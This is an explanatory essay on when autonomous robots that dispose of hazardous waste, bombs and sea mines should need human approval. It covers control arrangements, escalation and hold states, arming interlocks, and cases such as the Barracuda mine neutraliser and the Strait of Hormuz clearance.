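# Autonomous robots and the disposal of hazardous materials: when a person should have to approve

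## What a disposal decision is, and where a person can take part in it

Hazardous materials include unexploded munitions, toxic or reactive chemicals, and radioactive waste. Disposal means any act that ends the hazard or permanently removes the material, such as detonating, burning, neutralising or dissolving it, or sealing it in a waste container. Robots do some of this work because it injures and kills people, and a person at a safe distance has controlled most of them. Newer robots can recognise an object, plan a grasp or a cut, and carry it out. The University of Birmingham's Extreme Robotics Lab reports autonomous grasping of simulated waste and autonomous laser cutting of radioactive material inside British nuclear sites. Such a machine could also choose a disposal method and carry it out without human approval. The question is for which materials, and under which conditions, a person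 should have to approve first.

### One drum, four decisions

Suppose a tracked robot on an abandoned industrial site is facing an unlabeled steel drum with rust around its base. The robot has cameras, a gripper, a radiation detector and a combustible gas meter. What happens to the drum depends on four decisions: what the item is, whether to act now, which method to use, and whether to start.

Identifying the contents takes longest. Four US agencies (two for workplace safety, the Coast Guard and the Environmental Protection Agency) wrote a procedure for human crews in the *Occupational Safety and Health Guidance Manual for Hazardous Waste Site Activities* (1985), and its chapter *Handling Drums and Other Containers* would still be a fair specification for a robot. Before touching a drum, the crew checks it for corrosion, leaks and swelling. It also notes the shape of the lid and the type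 of metal, since a drum made of aluminium or nickel usually holds something extremely dangerous. The crew then uses instruments to measure radiation and vapour. These checks give only a provisional category, such as "leaking" or "shock-sensitive". Labels are of limited help because people reuse drums and often leave the old label on. Crews should therefore assume that an unlabelled drum is hazardous until tests show otherwise, and the Washington Administrative Code makes this a legal duty in Washington State (*WAC 296-843-18005*). The tests require a sample, so the crew has to open the drum, preferably with a remote tool such as a hydraulic piercer.

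In the same chapter, whether to act now depends on the drum's condition. A drum that bulges from internal pressure should stay where it is if at all possible. If lifting a drum of liquid would rupture it, the crew should immediately pump its contents into a sound drum.

The choice of disposal method depends only partly on the contents. A crew that knows it has an acid may neutralise it, ship it in its own container, or pour it into a tank with other wastes. To use the tank, the crew needs to know everything else in it, because acid reacts with cyanide to release hydrogen cyanide gas. Standard tests sort wastes into groups such as cyanides, oxidisers and water-reactive substances so that nobody combines two that react.

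The decision to start depends on facts that the other three decisions don't cover, above all who is standing nearby. For drums that may hold explosives, the agencies ask the crew to move nonessential staff away, sound a siren before and after the work, and keep in continuous contact with the site's safety officer or command post.

Different parties can make different decisions. In the Birmingham laser-cutting system, the operator picks the cutting plane with two mouse clicks, and software works out the path of the laser and the arm. In the lab's grasping system, the software picks the grasp and the operator decides whether the robot starts. Describing a robot as having "a human in the loop" is therefore not very informative unless the description specifies which of the four decisions the human makes.

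### Why the decision to start is different

Before the robot starts, correcting a mistake about the material's identity or the timing or method of disposal often takes only time. Afterward, the mistake is usually permanent, because nobody can reassemble a detonated shell or recover a burned chemical. Sealing waste into a container is easier to reverse, since workers can reopen it, but doing so costs money and involves further exposure to the contents.

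Human approval does not make a detonation any less final. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on software agents in regulated work, treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Approval can add a check beforehand, and the timing of that check matters. *Physical AI* (2026), on machines that act in the physical world, advises verifying identity and process conditions before an irreversible step, and resolving doubts while correction is still possible.

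Disposal can also harm people outside the site who had no part in the decision and no warning, through a blast, a plume of smoke or a release into a drain. A clumsy grasp, by comparison, damages the robot or the drum. Disposal also tends to destroy the evidence that would reveal a mistake. Once the drum has burned, nobody can test what was in it, so a robot that misreads one type of drum may keep doing so without anyone noticing. Photographs, instrument readings and a retained sample reduce this problem, but only if someone collects them before disposal starts.

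Preparation cannot always be separated clearly from disposal. Crystals at the neck of a laboratory bottle may be picric acid, a shock-sensitive explosive, and lifting the bottle could set them off. Approval just before the "dispose" command would come too late for such an item, because the robot might already have lifted it.

The evidence so far is discouraging for the idea that a robot could work out for itself which steps are irreversible and ask a person only before those. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) uses simulated manipulation tasks to measure whether a robot can get back from the state it has reached. Vision-language models, which take in images and text together, showed almost no ability to predict irreversible states when simply prompted to detect them. The model named in the paper, Qwen2-VL, dates from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The images did hold the relevant information, since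 a simple linear classifier could extract it from a vision model's internal features. But failure detectors did not carry over from one family of tasks to another with a different structure.

Designers of a disposal robot can use a cruder remedy. The robot has few destructive tools (a firing circuit, a burner, a valve), and they can put a lock on each one that works regardless of how the software interprets the scene. These locks cover the obvious cases, but not the bottle of picric acid, where the dangerous tool is the gripper.

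### Four arrangements between person and robot

Scales of robot autonomy go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which considered a person supervising a partly autonomous underwater vehicle. Later scales differ in their purpose and number of levels; *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for robots, has six. Four arrangements are enough for disposal.

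Under **remote control**, a person makes all four decisions and directs the robot's movements. This is the usual practice in bomb disposal. The operator has to judge a distant scene from camera images, and the performance of the whole team depends largely on that judgement, according to a feature in Army Technology from about 2013. Joysticks become impractical for arms with many joints. The communication link has to carry live video one way and commands the other, with little delay and few interruptions.

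Under **authorisation of each item**, the robot prepares the disposal but may not carry it out until a named person approves. The Birmingham grasping system applies the same rule to grasps. Its software separates the objects from the background, marks the parts that are easiest to grip, and overlays a virtual gripper on the camera picture. The robot moves only after the operator approves the simulated grasp. Similarly, the industrial bolting robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) starts each new step only after the operator has validated the previous one. That robot can return to its last known safe state after an error, which a disposal robot can't do once it has fired.

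Authorisation can work over a slow or patchy link, provided that the link delivers enough evidence to judge by and nobody can forge the reply. But someone has to be available for every item and think about each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of any system in which the user's only remaining role is to approve.

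Under **veto supervision**, the robot proceeds unless a watching person stops it. In the supervisory mode of *Hector UI* (2025), an interface for rescue and inspection robots, the operator sees the planned route and the task list and can pause or stop the mission at any time. The person must pay attention throughout and recognise trouble early enough to stop the robot before it acts. The link to the robot must be live and fast enough for the stop command to arrive in time.

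How well people supervise a robot depends partly on their expertise. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring four unknown tunnels and stepped in when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices, intermediate users and experts differed in when they intervened and how they decided to. The study was small and exploratory. It also tested navigation, where a late intervention may still help, while a late veto cannot undo a detonation.

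Under **advance approval**, people approve a procedure and its operating limits beforehand, and the machine then acts on each item without further approval. The operating limits are the stated range of items, quantities and conditions the approval covers. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) gives a hypothetical military example involving a ground vehicle. The commander approves a course of action, prioritizes concealment over speed, and leaves the details to the vehicle. The vehicle must report back if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, or if a detour adds more than 5% to the expected travel time.

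The link can be silent for most of such a mission, so people have to foresee, before it starts, the unusual items that will turn up in the field. Without limits, the arrangement would amount to unsupervised operation, for which *ARC* offers no route to approval on the ground that the available evidence cannot yet support it.

The arrangements differ in what happens if the operator faints or the radio fails. Under remote control or authorisation, no disposal starts. Under veto supervision, it goes ahead unless the designers have made the robot require a live link to proceed. Under advance approval, it goes ahead by design, as long as the item is within the operating limits.

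Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a system that could do the whole job can still be required to consult its user before each action. One robot can also combine forms of human control, such as advance approval for inspection, remote control for opening the drum, and authorisation for the action that ends the hazard.

### Stopping to ask, and waiting for the answer

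Any arrangement short of full remote control needs an escalation rule for when the robot must stop and pass the decision to a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents built on language models, lists irreversible operations, sensitive data and confidence below a threshold as typical triggers. The 1985 drum manual has escalation rules for human crews. If radiation exceeds the background level, the crew immediately contacts a radiation specialist and leaves the drum alone until a specialist has advised them. If a drum may contain explosives, the crew gets specialised help before handling it.

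These older rules have one clear advantage over a confidence threshold, which is that they rest on things anyone can observe or measure, whereas the threshold is only as good as the robot's estimate of its own reliability. But the rules cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down. Deciding where to set a confidence threshold takes both calculation and experiment.

A robot waiting for an answer also needs a hold state, a condition chosen so that waiting adds as little danger as possible. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for business software, a request for approval can end in approval, rejection or a timeout, and after a timeout the system either terminates the operation or holds. Software can often hold without causing harm, but a drum in a robot's gripper keeps leaking while the robot waits, and terminating the operation doesn't settle where the drum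 should go. A better hold state would be the drum inside an overpack (a larger drum that contains the leak), with the robot at a distance and its sensors still running. *Physical AI* gives a laboratory example of the same idea. When a cap slips on a vial, the robot should first keep the vial supported and limit any further force, and only then gather evidence about what to do next.

### How automatic disposal can fail

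The main failures are easy to picture with ordinary items:

- Misclassification: the robot takes an item for something it is not. A reused drum still has a solvent label, and the robot sends what is now a drum of pesticide to be burned as solvent.
- Wrong quantity: it recognises an explosive correctly but counts one stick where there are five, and the blast reaches beyond the cleared area.
- Wrong method: it correctly identifies sodium metal and washes it away with water, which reacts violently with sodium.
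- People or property not seen: a worker is kneeling behind a stack of pallets, outside the camera's view.
- Faulty sensor: a gas meter with a blocked inlet reads zero, and the robot starts a hot cut in flammable vapour.
- Tampering: someone swaps the barcodes on two containers, or sends a false approval over the radio.
- Correct action at the wrong moment: the robot begins a neutralisation that releases fumes, as planned, while the ventilation is off for repair.

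A person who must approve each disposal will not catch all of these. For example, an operator who sees only the blocked meter's reading will see zero, just as the robot does. Approval helps most when the person knows something the robot does not, such as the repair schedule or that a delivery arrived this morning.

### Two reasonable fears

Those who want a person to approve every disposal fear that a machine will destroy the wrong thing. Disposal is final, strangers may bear the harm, and the error may leave no trace. A person may notice that a situation is odd even when no rule covers it, and the public can hold a named approver to account. The approver can review the evidence and approve or refuse the disposal from another building, away from the hazard.

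Those who want more automatic action worry about the dangers of waiting for approval and of sending someone to look. A leak can spread while a request waits. When camera images are inconclusive, the cautious choice is often to send someone in, but the drum manual warns that accidents are frequent during handling and that sampling can be among the most hazardous tasks on a site. The Extreme Robotics Lab also argues that the backlog of nuclear waste, which it puts at 4.9 million tonnes in the United Kingdom alone, demands more automation, even though it considers the industry justifiably wary of autonomous control.

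Human judgement is no guarantee against the first fear either. In July 2025 a grenade killed three Los Angeles County sheriff's detectives at a training facility, the day after their team recovered two grenades from an apartment complex. The sheriff said the detectives had X-rayed the devices and believed they were inert (Associated Press, *State finds explosion that killed LA County deputies involved serious safety violations*, 2026).

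## Bomb-disposal robots: the operator fires

Bomb-disposal teams have used robots since 1972. Software has since taken over some of the driving and arm movements and, recently, some of the search for explosives. With the robots whose control arrangements are public, a person still decides whether to fire. After one British trial, however, neither the ministry nor the supplier said who gave the command to fire.

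### From a garden wheelbarrow to a robot dog

The first of these robots was built during the conflict in Northern Ireland, which killed 23 bomb-disposal specialists, according to the MP Jim Shannon, speaking in Parliament and cited in UA.News' *British Army acquires robots for bomb disposal*. *The Very First Bomb Disposal Robot*, a short history on Military.com, describes how Lieutenant-Colonel Peter Miller used the chassis of an electric wheelbarrow in 1972 to carry a hook beneath a suspect car. Soldiers could then tow the car to a safe place without anyone walking up to it. Tracks soon replaced the wheels. The robot, known as the Wheelbarrow, came to be used to examine suspect devices in detail while its operator stayed out of danger, according to the RAF Museum's *Remotec Wheelbarrow Mk.7*.

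The early robot did little more than keep the operator at a distance from the device. The operator still had to work out what the device was and what to do about it, often with other tools. In 1978 a New Zealand officer, Colonel Campbell, made this point by comparing the Wheelbarrow robot to "one club in a golf bag" (newspaper report, *Purchase of robots ‘insurance premium’*, Papers Past).

Automation came gradually. The Wheelbarrow Mk 9 of about 2010 could move its arm to pre-set positions, according to Pioneer's *Keeping Danger at Bay*, so the operator did not have to steer every routine movement. The US Navy had begun a more ambitious programme in January 2007. *Cooperative robotics* (Del Signore, Czop and Hacker, 2008) described how the Navy would demonstrate autonomous functions to disposal technicians, use focus groups to learn what they needed, and adapt the functions to small robots.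 Each function had to fit within existing disposal procedures.

The Navy's ordnance disposal technology division paid Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC) for a "click and go" driving system. As NREC describes it in *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, the operator clicks on a target, and the robot plans a route and drives there. The operator can see the robot's surroundings through a ring of cameras and take control at any point. This is veto supervision of the driving only. NREC claims that the system lowers the operator's workload and leaves more attention for reconnaissance, but it gives no measurements.

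By February 2025 robots could do more. The UK Ministry of Defence's *New robots lead the way in bomb disposal innovation* describes a four-day trial run by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Robots opened and closed doors autonomously, climbed stairs and inspected improvised explosive devices. They then fired disruptors (tools that break a bomb apart, ideally before it can explode), including one mounted on a robot dog. Drones overhead used AI to detect threats and people.

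The ministry used the word "autonomous" for the doors and for the drones' detection work, but not for the firing. MCL (2025), the company that integrated the equipment on the dog, claimed autonomous navigation and "enhanced operator safety through remote operation". Neither the ministry nor MCL said who gave the firing command. Most likely an operator fired from a distance, since both present the robots as a way to keep operators away from the bomb. A minister later told Parliament that Dstl had run three more trials of land robots by December 2025, but he gave no results in his written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Bomb Disposal*, 2025).

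### Keeping driving and firing apart

A self-driving robot that carries a disruptor must not fire because of a navigation fault or a garbled radio message. The general remedy is to make firing depend on several signals that travel separately. A US patent for an armed vehicle, *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* (2024), shows how this can work. The vehicle has a different purpose from bomb disposal, but the problem of unintended firing is much the same.

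In the patent's design, the weapon fires only if three signals are present together:

- an activation signal, which the operator sends to let the vehicle's software take control;
- an arming signal, which the operator sends with a physical switch;
- a trigger signal, which comes from the vehicle's targeting software.

The operator has to act twice. The first action hands over control but does not permit a shot. When the software later finds a target, it prompts the operator for approval and shows still images and a map. The operator arms the weapon only after this prompt.

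The arming signal runs through its own hardware circuit. While the switch is open, neither the driving software nor the targeting software can close the circuit. The firing system also reports the circuit's actual state to the operator, who would otherwise have to trust that the switch had worked.

The equipment constantly checks every channel for lost connections and transmission errors. A severe fault shuts off the signal on the affected channel. Firing needs all three signals, so a lost link or a loss of power at the operator's panel prevents it, just as a refusal would.

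An approval can also become outdated. Before the vehicle fires, its software checks that it has tracked the same target without interruption since requesting approval, that the approval came within the time limit, and that the system has remained stable. A disposal robot would need similar checks. If it slips on a wet floor after a technician approves a shot at a suitcase, it could hit whatever is behind the suitcase instead.

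The inventors go too far in asserting that, whatever errors occur, the separate units ensure that unintended firing "will not happen". The patent describes a design and reports no tests, and the argument assumes that the units fail independently. More importantly, the barriers stop only shots that nobody approved, not shots that the operator approved on bad evidence. In this design, the targeting software selects the images and threat categories that the operator sees, so a software mistake can appear on the screen as a recommendation.

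Separate signals for arming and firing also allow either a person or software to fire the weapon. In the patent, the software fires it after a person has armed it. On a bomb-disposal robot, the operator could give both commands. Either arrangement counts as authorisation of each item.

The default of not firing is a hold state, and waiting can do harm. If the police have emptied the street, waiting mostly endangers property and keeps people out of their homes for longer. If the bomb has a timer and someone is trapped in the next building, that person could die. The default is still sensible for a robot that has lost contact with its operator, because the robot cannot determine which of these situations it is in.

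### Why technicians keep the decision

Unlike an old solvent label on a drum, which misleads people by accident, a bomb can be designed to mislead them. Its maker can choose how it looks, where it sits and what happens when someone touches it. This matters for automatic disposal because deliberate deception undermines the usual way of showing that recognition software is reliable.

If the software identifies 990 of 1,000 test devices correctly, it should do about as well on new devices that resemble those in the test. But a bomb maker who finds out which kind of device the software gets wrong can build only that kind, and the software could then misclassify every one. In that case, the 1% error rate and the confidence figure that the software gives with its answer are almost useless to the disposal team.

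Bomb makers can deceive technicians too, and technicians also make mistakes when no one is deceiving them, as the Los Angeles grenade deaths suggest. But technicians have the advantage of context. They can ask who reported the object, why anyone would leave it there, and whether it is meant to draw the team toward something else. A technician who sees only the robot's video and has a minute to press a button loses much of this advantage.

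If someone has wired a door to a bomb as a trap, a robot that opens the door will set off the explosion before the operator decides whether to fire the disruptor. A robot can reasonably open doors on its own in a corridor that the team has already checked. Close to a suspect device, it should ask before it touches anything, for the same reason that it should ask before lifting the bottle with picric acid crystals.

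The variety of devices is a problem even when no one is trying to deceive. British teams deal with about 2,300 incidents a year in the United Kingdom, from Second World War munitions to the improvised bombs of criminals and terrorists, according to a minister's speech in Parallel Parliament's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal Community Debate* (2024). They also prepare for devices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear payloads. Software can compare a wartime shell with known examples because factories made shells in large numbers, but an improvised device may be the only one of its kind.

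This also makes advance approval difficult, since people can't approve a procedure that doesn't exist. Lodhammar and Wilkinson (2021), in *Mechanical Equipment in IED Clearance*, report that the United Nations Mine Action Service had no clear doctrine for using mechanical equipment against improvised devices in Iraq, which caused resistance and criticism. An autonomous robot would need a more exact doctrine than a machine with a driver.

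The parts of an improvised bomb may help investigators find out who built it and help the next team prepare for a new design. The quickest way to end the hazard may also destroy the most evidence or do the most damage to the building. Lieutenant Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy said in Shephard Media's *UK still trusts aged systems for EOD missions* (2011) that British practice is to leave as little collateral damage as possible. People have to decide how much extra risk to accept to keep evidence intact or a shop undamaged, though software can apply their decision.

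Finally, the cordon must be clear. The robot's cameras point at the device, so they will not show a resident who has slipped back home. The technician can call the police officers on the cordon to check, but machines may eventually be better at this. The Ministry of Defence listed monitoring safety cordons among the uses of the drones in its 2025 trial. The firing circuit could stay open, preventing the robot from firing, whenever a drone detects a person inside the cordon. The machine could then block the technician's command to fire without having permission to fire on its own.

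### The case for more autonomy

*Intelligent Systems in EOD*, an opinion piece from the Australian Army Research Centre, calls current robots "dumb" because they rely entirely on manual inputs, which adds to the technician's mental and physical load. It proposes automating the work in stages. At first, the robot would drive itself to a safe distance from the device while the technician plans. Later, software would compare sensor readings with databases of known weapons and suggest solutions. Eventually, systems could clear leftover munitions from a marked area after a war without human input.

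Radio links are another weakness. An enemy can jam them, and a team's own jammers, which block radio signals that might set off a bomb, can interfere with them too. Stevens insisted that robots in uncertain areas should always have the option of a cable, because otherwise a person has to go forward and the robot has lost its purpose. But a team that falls back on the cable may have to bring its operator much closer to the bomb. According to Pioneer, the Wheelbarrow Mk 9 could work more than a kilometre away by radio, up to 500 metres by optical fibre, and up to 150 metres by cable.

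Robots also break down, or reach the device but cannot do the job. Shephard Media reported that a single repair unit in Baghdad fixed about 1,800 robots in the year to April 2010. When a robot fails beside a bomb, the technician may have to put on a protective suit and walk to the bomb. Requiring a person to approve every shot does not protect the technician on that walk, but a more capable robot might make the walk unnecessary.

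These are good reasons to automate much of the work, but weaker reasons to automate the decision to fire. Self-driving reduces the workload without involving the firing circuit, and a better arm would address failures caused by clumsiness. A robot that loses its link could back away along the route it came by, or stay still until the team restores contact. If it fired instead, it would do so with no confirmation that the cordon was still clear.

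The numbers also give no evidence that approval is slowing British teams down. The teams handle 2,300 incidents a year, about six a day for the whole country, and evacuating a street takes far longer than approving a shot.

A former battlefield is different because it may hold thousands of munitions of the same few types, and a technician who had to approve each one could become the bottleneck. If the area is marked and empty of people, and the munitions are factory-made, most of the reasons for case-by-case judgement are weaker. Advance approval with strict operating limits could then be justified. The difficulty is establishing that nobody has laid traps among the ordinary shells, which is again a question about deception. The Australian author offers no evidence that software can rule out such traps, and until someone does, people would have to check the area before the machines start.

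### New machines, and the same division of work

Britain's recent purchases have mostly improved remote control. The Army replaced robots it had used since 1995 with 122 T7s from the American company L3Harris, according to Shephard Media's *L3Harris delivers final bomb disposal robot*. Defence Equipment & Support, the Ministry of Defence's purchasing body, then bought 50 of the smaller T4, which can get into tighter spaces. In September 2025 it declared the T4 ready for initial use, according to Joint Forces' *UK MoD Declares L3Harris T4 Initial Operating Capability* (2025). The T4 is also intended for hazardous materials and chemical threats, according to the ministry's *New bomb disposal robots for the British Army*.

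The T4 has high-definition cameras, which give the operator a better view than the Wheelbarrow does, and haptic controls, which let the operator feel some of what the arm is doing. An L3Harris manager quoted in DE&S's *First batch of high-tech robots delivered to UK forces* says it lets operators neutralise threats from a safe distance, which is also the Wheelbarrow's purpose.

Recognition is changing faster. In April 2026, Dstl's *Drones using AI to spot explosive dangers and help keep soldiers safe* announced the results of a trial at an Army base in Essex. Over several weeks, small drones flew over dozens of replica mines and other munitions on varied terrain and sent sensor data to Army operators, who used AI tools to locate and identify the items. The tools did not start any disposal. In the Ministry of Defence's account, *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military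 personnel*, the technology helps bomb-disposal experts recognise threats faster, and the experts then dispose of the munitions.

Dstl also reported that it could rapidly retrain the AI models to recognise new types of threat. This helps when an enemy changes its weapons, but retraining needs examples, and somebody has to deal with the first new device before any exist. Neither announcement gave a rate of missed munitions or false alarms. The testers laid the replicas themselves, so the trial cannot show how well the tools would work against a bomb maker who was trying to defeat them. Dstl planned further trials in 2026.

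The humanoid robot Roger, from the American start-up Minerva Humanoids, divides the work differently. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through cameras in the robot's head, and moves its arms by moving their own. Software handles walking, balance and getting up after a fall. According to *Замість сапера до вибухівки піде гуманоїд Roger*, a 2026 report from Ukraine's 24tv.ua, Minerva wants to spare technicians the walk in the protective suit by giving them remote hands that can use ordinary tools. Dominic Asquith, who runs the company's hazardous operations, says that every operator knows that walk. Asquith has a commercial interest in the robot, but Stevens made much the same point about failed robots fifteen years earlier.

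Roger leaves the operator in charge of the delicate work, which suits devices that nobody has seen before. But software controls the robot's balance, which is barely a concern with tracked robots. A fall beside a sensitive device could set it off, so the safety case has to cover balance even though the operator makes every decision about the bomb. The arms also need a good live link. One of Minerva's proposed tasks is to place a portable jammer next to a suspicious drone, and the robot would have to keep its own link working while the jammer was on.

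Minerva has demonstrated Roger at NATO's centre for explosive ordnance disposal in Slovakia, but NATO has not bought it. The company planned its first paid pilot projects for autumn 2026. It has not published the robot's battery life, speed, maximum load or handling precision, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether Roger could finish the jobs that now require a technician to approach on foot.

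## Sea-mine neutralisers: approval over a weak underwater link

Navies can destroy sea mines with small underwater vehicles that carry an explosive charge. Many send live video to an operator through a trailing cable. BAE Systems' Archerfish works this way, according to Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*, a Reuters report from April 2026, and so does the German SeaFox. A vehicle without a cable can move more freely, but radio fades within a short distance in seawater, so it has to send its pictures by sound. Acoustic links are slow and often fail. The US Navy still wants a person to approve each detonation, so designers have to decide what a vehicle should do if it is hovering beside a mine and gets no answer.

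### One Barracuda mission

Raytheon, a business of the American company RTX, is developing a neutraliser called Barracuda for the US Navy. It weighs 26 pounds (12 kg), is 48 inches (1.2 m) long and carries one charge, according to the magazine Seapower. Raytheon's Andy Wilde explained a typical mission to Osborn, in *U.S. Navy continues to fast-track a “take the man out...”*:

1. An uncrewed boat tows a sonar, the AQS-20C, which detects an object that may be a mine.
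2. Barracuda receives the object's position through an acoustic modem and swims toward it.
3. It finds the object again with its own sonar, comes within two or three feet, stops and hovers.
4. Its camera takes a picture and sends it back to the operator.
5. The operator decides whether the object is a mine and whether to blow it up.
6. If the operator approves, Barracuda detonates, destroying itself along with the mine.

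The operator authorises each item separately, by identifying the object and starting its disposal. Raytheon had already chosen the method when it built the vehicle around a single charge.

The close-up picture matters because sonar can easily mislead. A simple detector looks for anything that reflects sound more strongly than its surroundings, and on a textured seabed this produces many false alarms, according to a 2011 paper that Osborn quotes. In cloudy water, though, the operator may see very little on camera, even from two feet away.

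In July 2025 RTX (2025) announced that Barracuda had operated without a tether for the first time, in open water in Narragansett Bay, Rhode Island. The company said the vehicle navigated, communicated, and detected and identified targets autonomously, but gave no error rates or figures on link quality. Removing the tether was a smaller step than it sounds. Bill Guarini, a Raytheon director, had told Fabey (2025), in *Navy League 2025*, that the tether in the earlier tests only recorded data and carried no commands.

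Raytheon's Guarini said in April 2025 that Barracuda would enter service in 2027, but RTX's July announcement put both initial service and first production "by 2030". Entry into service between 2028 and 2030 is more likely than in 2027. HigherGov's *Barracuda Mine Neutralization* (2025) lists a Navy forecast from December 2025 that puts the production contract around the first quarter of 2028. To meet the 2027 date, the Navy would probably have to declare Barracuda ready using development vehicles.

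### Could Barracuda have worked alone?

At a symposium in January, apparently in 2020, Wilde and Captain Danielle George, then the Navy's mine warfare programme manager, told Osborn that the sonar and Barracuda could already work together with complete autonomy. They said doctrine required a person to decide whether to explode the mine. George added that the Navy did not plan to use Barracuda autonomously.

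The claim is true in the narrow sense that software able to recognise a target and detonate a charge can do one after the other without a person's approval. It would have been easy to remove the approval step from the Navy's demonstration, in which an algorithm picked out the target and sent the operator a snapshot with a question that George paraphrased as "do you want me to blow this up?"

It is much harder to show that the algorithm would have picked the right objects, and neither George nor Wilde gave an error rate. The demonstration used a substitute for the planned boat, which was still in testing. Barracuda was a prototype awaiting its critical design review, which the Navy completed in July 2023. Even without the doctrine, the Navy would not have had enough evidence to let Barracuda decide alone.

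Four years later, Seapower (2024) reported that an operator would confirm the mine "for now". The magazine had interviewed Raytheon but did not attribute those two words to the company or the Navy, so they are weak evidence of a plan to remove the operator. A person still made the final decision in RTX's 2025 announcement and in the Navy's budget plans for 2025 and 2026, as summarised in HigherGov's *Surface & Shallow Water Mine Countermeasures*.

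### What the Navy asked for in 2026

The Navy's clearest recent statement of its position is in the rules of a competition for commercial mine-clearing systems, which it ran with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. The unit's *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge* (2026) requires "Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) authorization". The vehicle must send an operations centre enough data for positive identification, and it may destroy the mine only after the operator approves. These rules applied to one competition and are separate from the general US directive on autonomy in weapons.

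The rules also show how the Navy hopes to make approval work over a bad link. Entrants' vehicles were to send their requests over degraded, encrypted connections and need no more than three operator decisions per track, the competition's term for a type of mission. A vehicle attacking a mine in the water column had to stay within two metres of its position in a current of up to two knots. The limit was one metre for a seabed mine. Explosives and batteries were to stay separate from the vehicle, and from each other, until use.

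The performance targets help explain why the Navy wants a person to check. For vehicles that search the seabed, the Navy preferred at least a 60% chance of classifying a mine correctly and at most a 40% chance of a false alarm. Suppose a shipping lane contains 10 mines and 100 rocks that look like mines, and the false-alarm rate applies to each rock. A vehicle that just met the targets would report 6 mines and 40 rocks. If the Navy attacked every reported object, it would use 40 of its 46 charges on rocks. Vehicles that attack seabed mines had to reject 95% of the clutter. That would leave 5 of the 100 rocks, and an operator with a good close-up picture could probably rule out most of them.

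But the operator can't do anything about the four mines that the search vehicle missed, and may also mistake a silt-covered mine for a rock. At sea this second error can be worse than an unnecessary detonation, because a mine left in a lane that the Navy has declared safe can sink a ship. Blowing up a rock usually just wastes a vehicle, though blowing up a pipeline or a cable would be serious. Refusing approval is therefore not always the cautious choice, and an object that an operator has refused to destroy should stay on the chart as unresolved until someone looks at it again.

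Development was quick despite the requirement for approval. *Navy selects 3 companies to develop mine countermeasure technology* (Ceder, 2026) reported in October 2026 that BeeX, BlackSea Technologies and Vatn Systems had won prizes. A Navy programme manager said the project had gone from an open call to tests on the water, contracting options and initial operational planning in less than four months.

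### When no answer comes

Rear Admiral Mark Behning, who directs the Navy's undersea warfare division, listed the lack of persistent communications and navigation among the difficulties of operating underwater vehicles for long periods, according to AFCEA's *Autonomous Systems May Take Man Out of Minefields for U.S. Navy* (2026). An acoustic modem carrying 5,000 bits a second would take 80 seconds to send even one compressed picture of 50 kilobytes, if nothing went wrong. In a two-knot current, a vehicle with its motors off would drift about 80 metres in that time, so it has to use power to stay beside the mine. The operator's reply can be much shorter, but it can still get lost.

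If the vehicle gets no reply, it cannot distinguish whether the picture failed to arrive, the operator is still studying it, or the reply was lost. An automatic "received" message would help by confirming that a person has the picture and that waiting is worthwhile. Similarly, if the operator sends an approval and nothing comes back, the charge may be about to explode, or the vehicle may never have received the message. Everyone nearby has to treat the charge as live until they know what happened to it.

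Osborn, Seapower and RTX describe what Barracuda does when an operator answers, but not what it does when nobody answers. Designers have at least five options for this default.

| Default | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Wait beside the mine | A late approval can still work | The battery runs down, or the current pushes the vehicle into the mine |
| Surface | Radio contact becomes possible | A ship may hit the charge or an enemy may take it, and the vehicle loses its target |
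| Withdraw to a set point | The vehicle can try the link again away from the mine | It may bring a live charge toward its own crew, and it has to find the mine again |
| Abandon the mission and sink | Nothing explodes unexpectedly | A live charge stays on the seabed, where a fishing net or a diver may disturb it |
| Proceed with the detonation | If the charge works, no live charge remains | The vehicle may destroy the wrong object or kill someone nearby |

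The vehicle should wait only while it has enough power left to leave the mine and do something else, because a dead battery would end the mission. A sensible order would be to wait first, then withdraw and try the link again, and then go to a recovery point or surface, depending on who else is in the area. Abandoning the vehicle would be the last resort, and its last known position would have to go on the chart.

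Designers can reduce the danger of all four cautious defaults by keeping the charge unarmed until approval arrives. The patent for an armed land vehicle used the same principle in its separate arming circuit. A mechanism that permanently disables the detonator after a set time would also help. Neither measure removes the explosive, so somebody still has to recover or destroy the vehicle.

A vehicle that loses its link before receiving approval should not detonate, even if it is expendable, like Barracuda. The operator may have wanted to refuse because a fishing boat had entered the area or divers were in the water, and the refusal would not reach the vehicle. If the approval arrived before the link broke, the vehicle could reasonably detonate, provided that it had kept track of the same object and the approval had not expired.

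A British system avoids part of the problem by separating the vehicle from the charge. Schuler (2026), in *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape*, describes the Defender-Viper, a remotely operated vehicle that attaches a charge to the mine. A separate system then fires the charge from a safe distance. The vehicle can leave before anyone decides to fire, which gives people time to check the area. But if the firing link fails, the charge stays on a live mine, and someone has to deal with both.

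### Clearing the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran used the threat of mines to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Nobody outside Iran seems to know how many mines it laid. Reuters had reported about a dozen by March. In June the International Maritime Organization put the number at about 80, according to a Financial Times report cited in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz mines* (Stephen, 2026). The only confirmed sighting in that account was by a Pakistani survey vessel in May.

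The American operation lasted four months and took place mostly at night. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could go to it in small inflatable boats and attach an explosive charge. Robotic craft could also destroy mines, but Stephen does not report how many the divers and the robots each destroyed.

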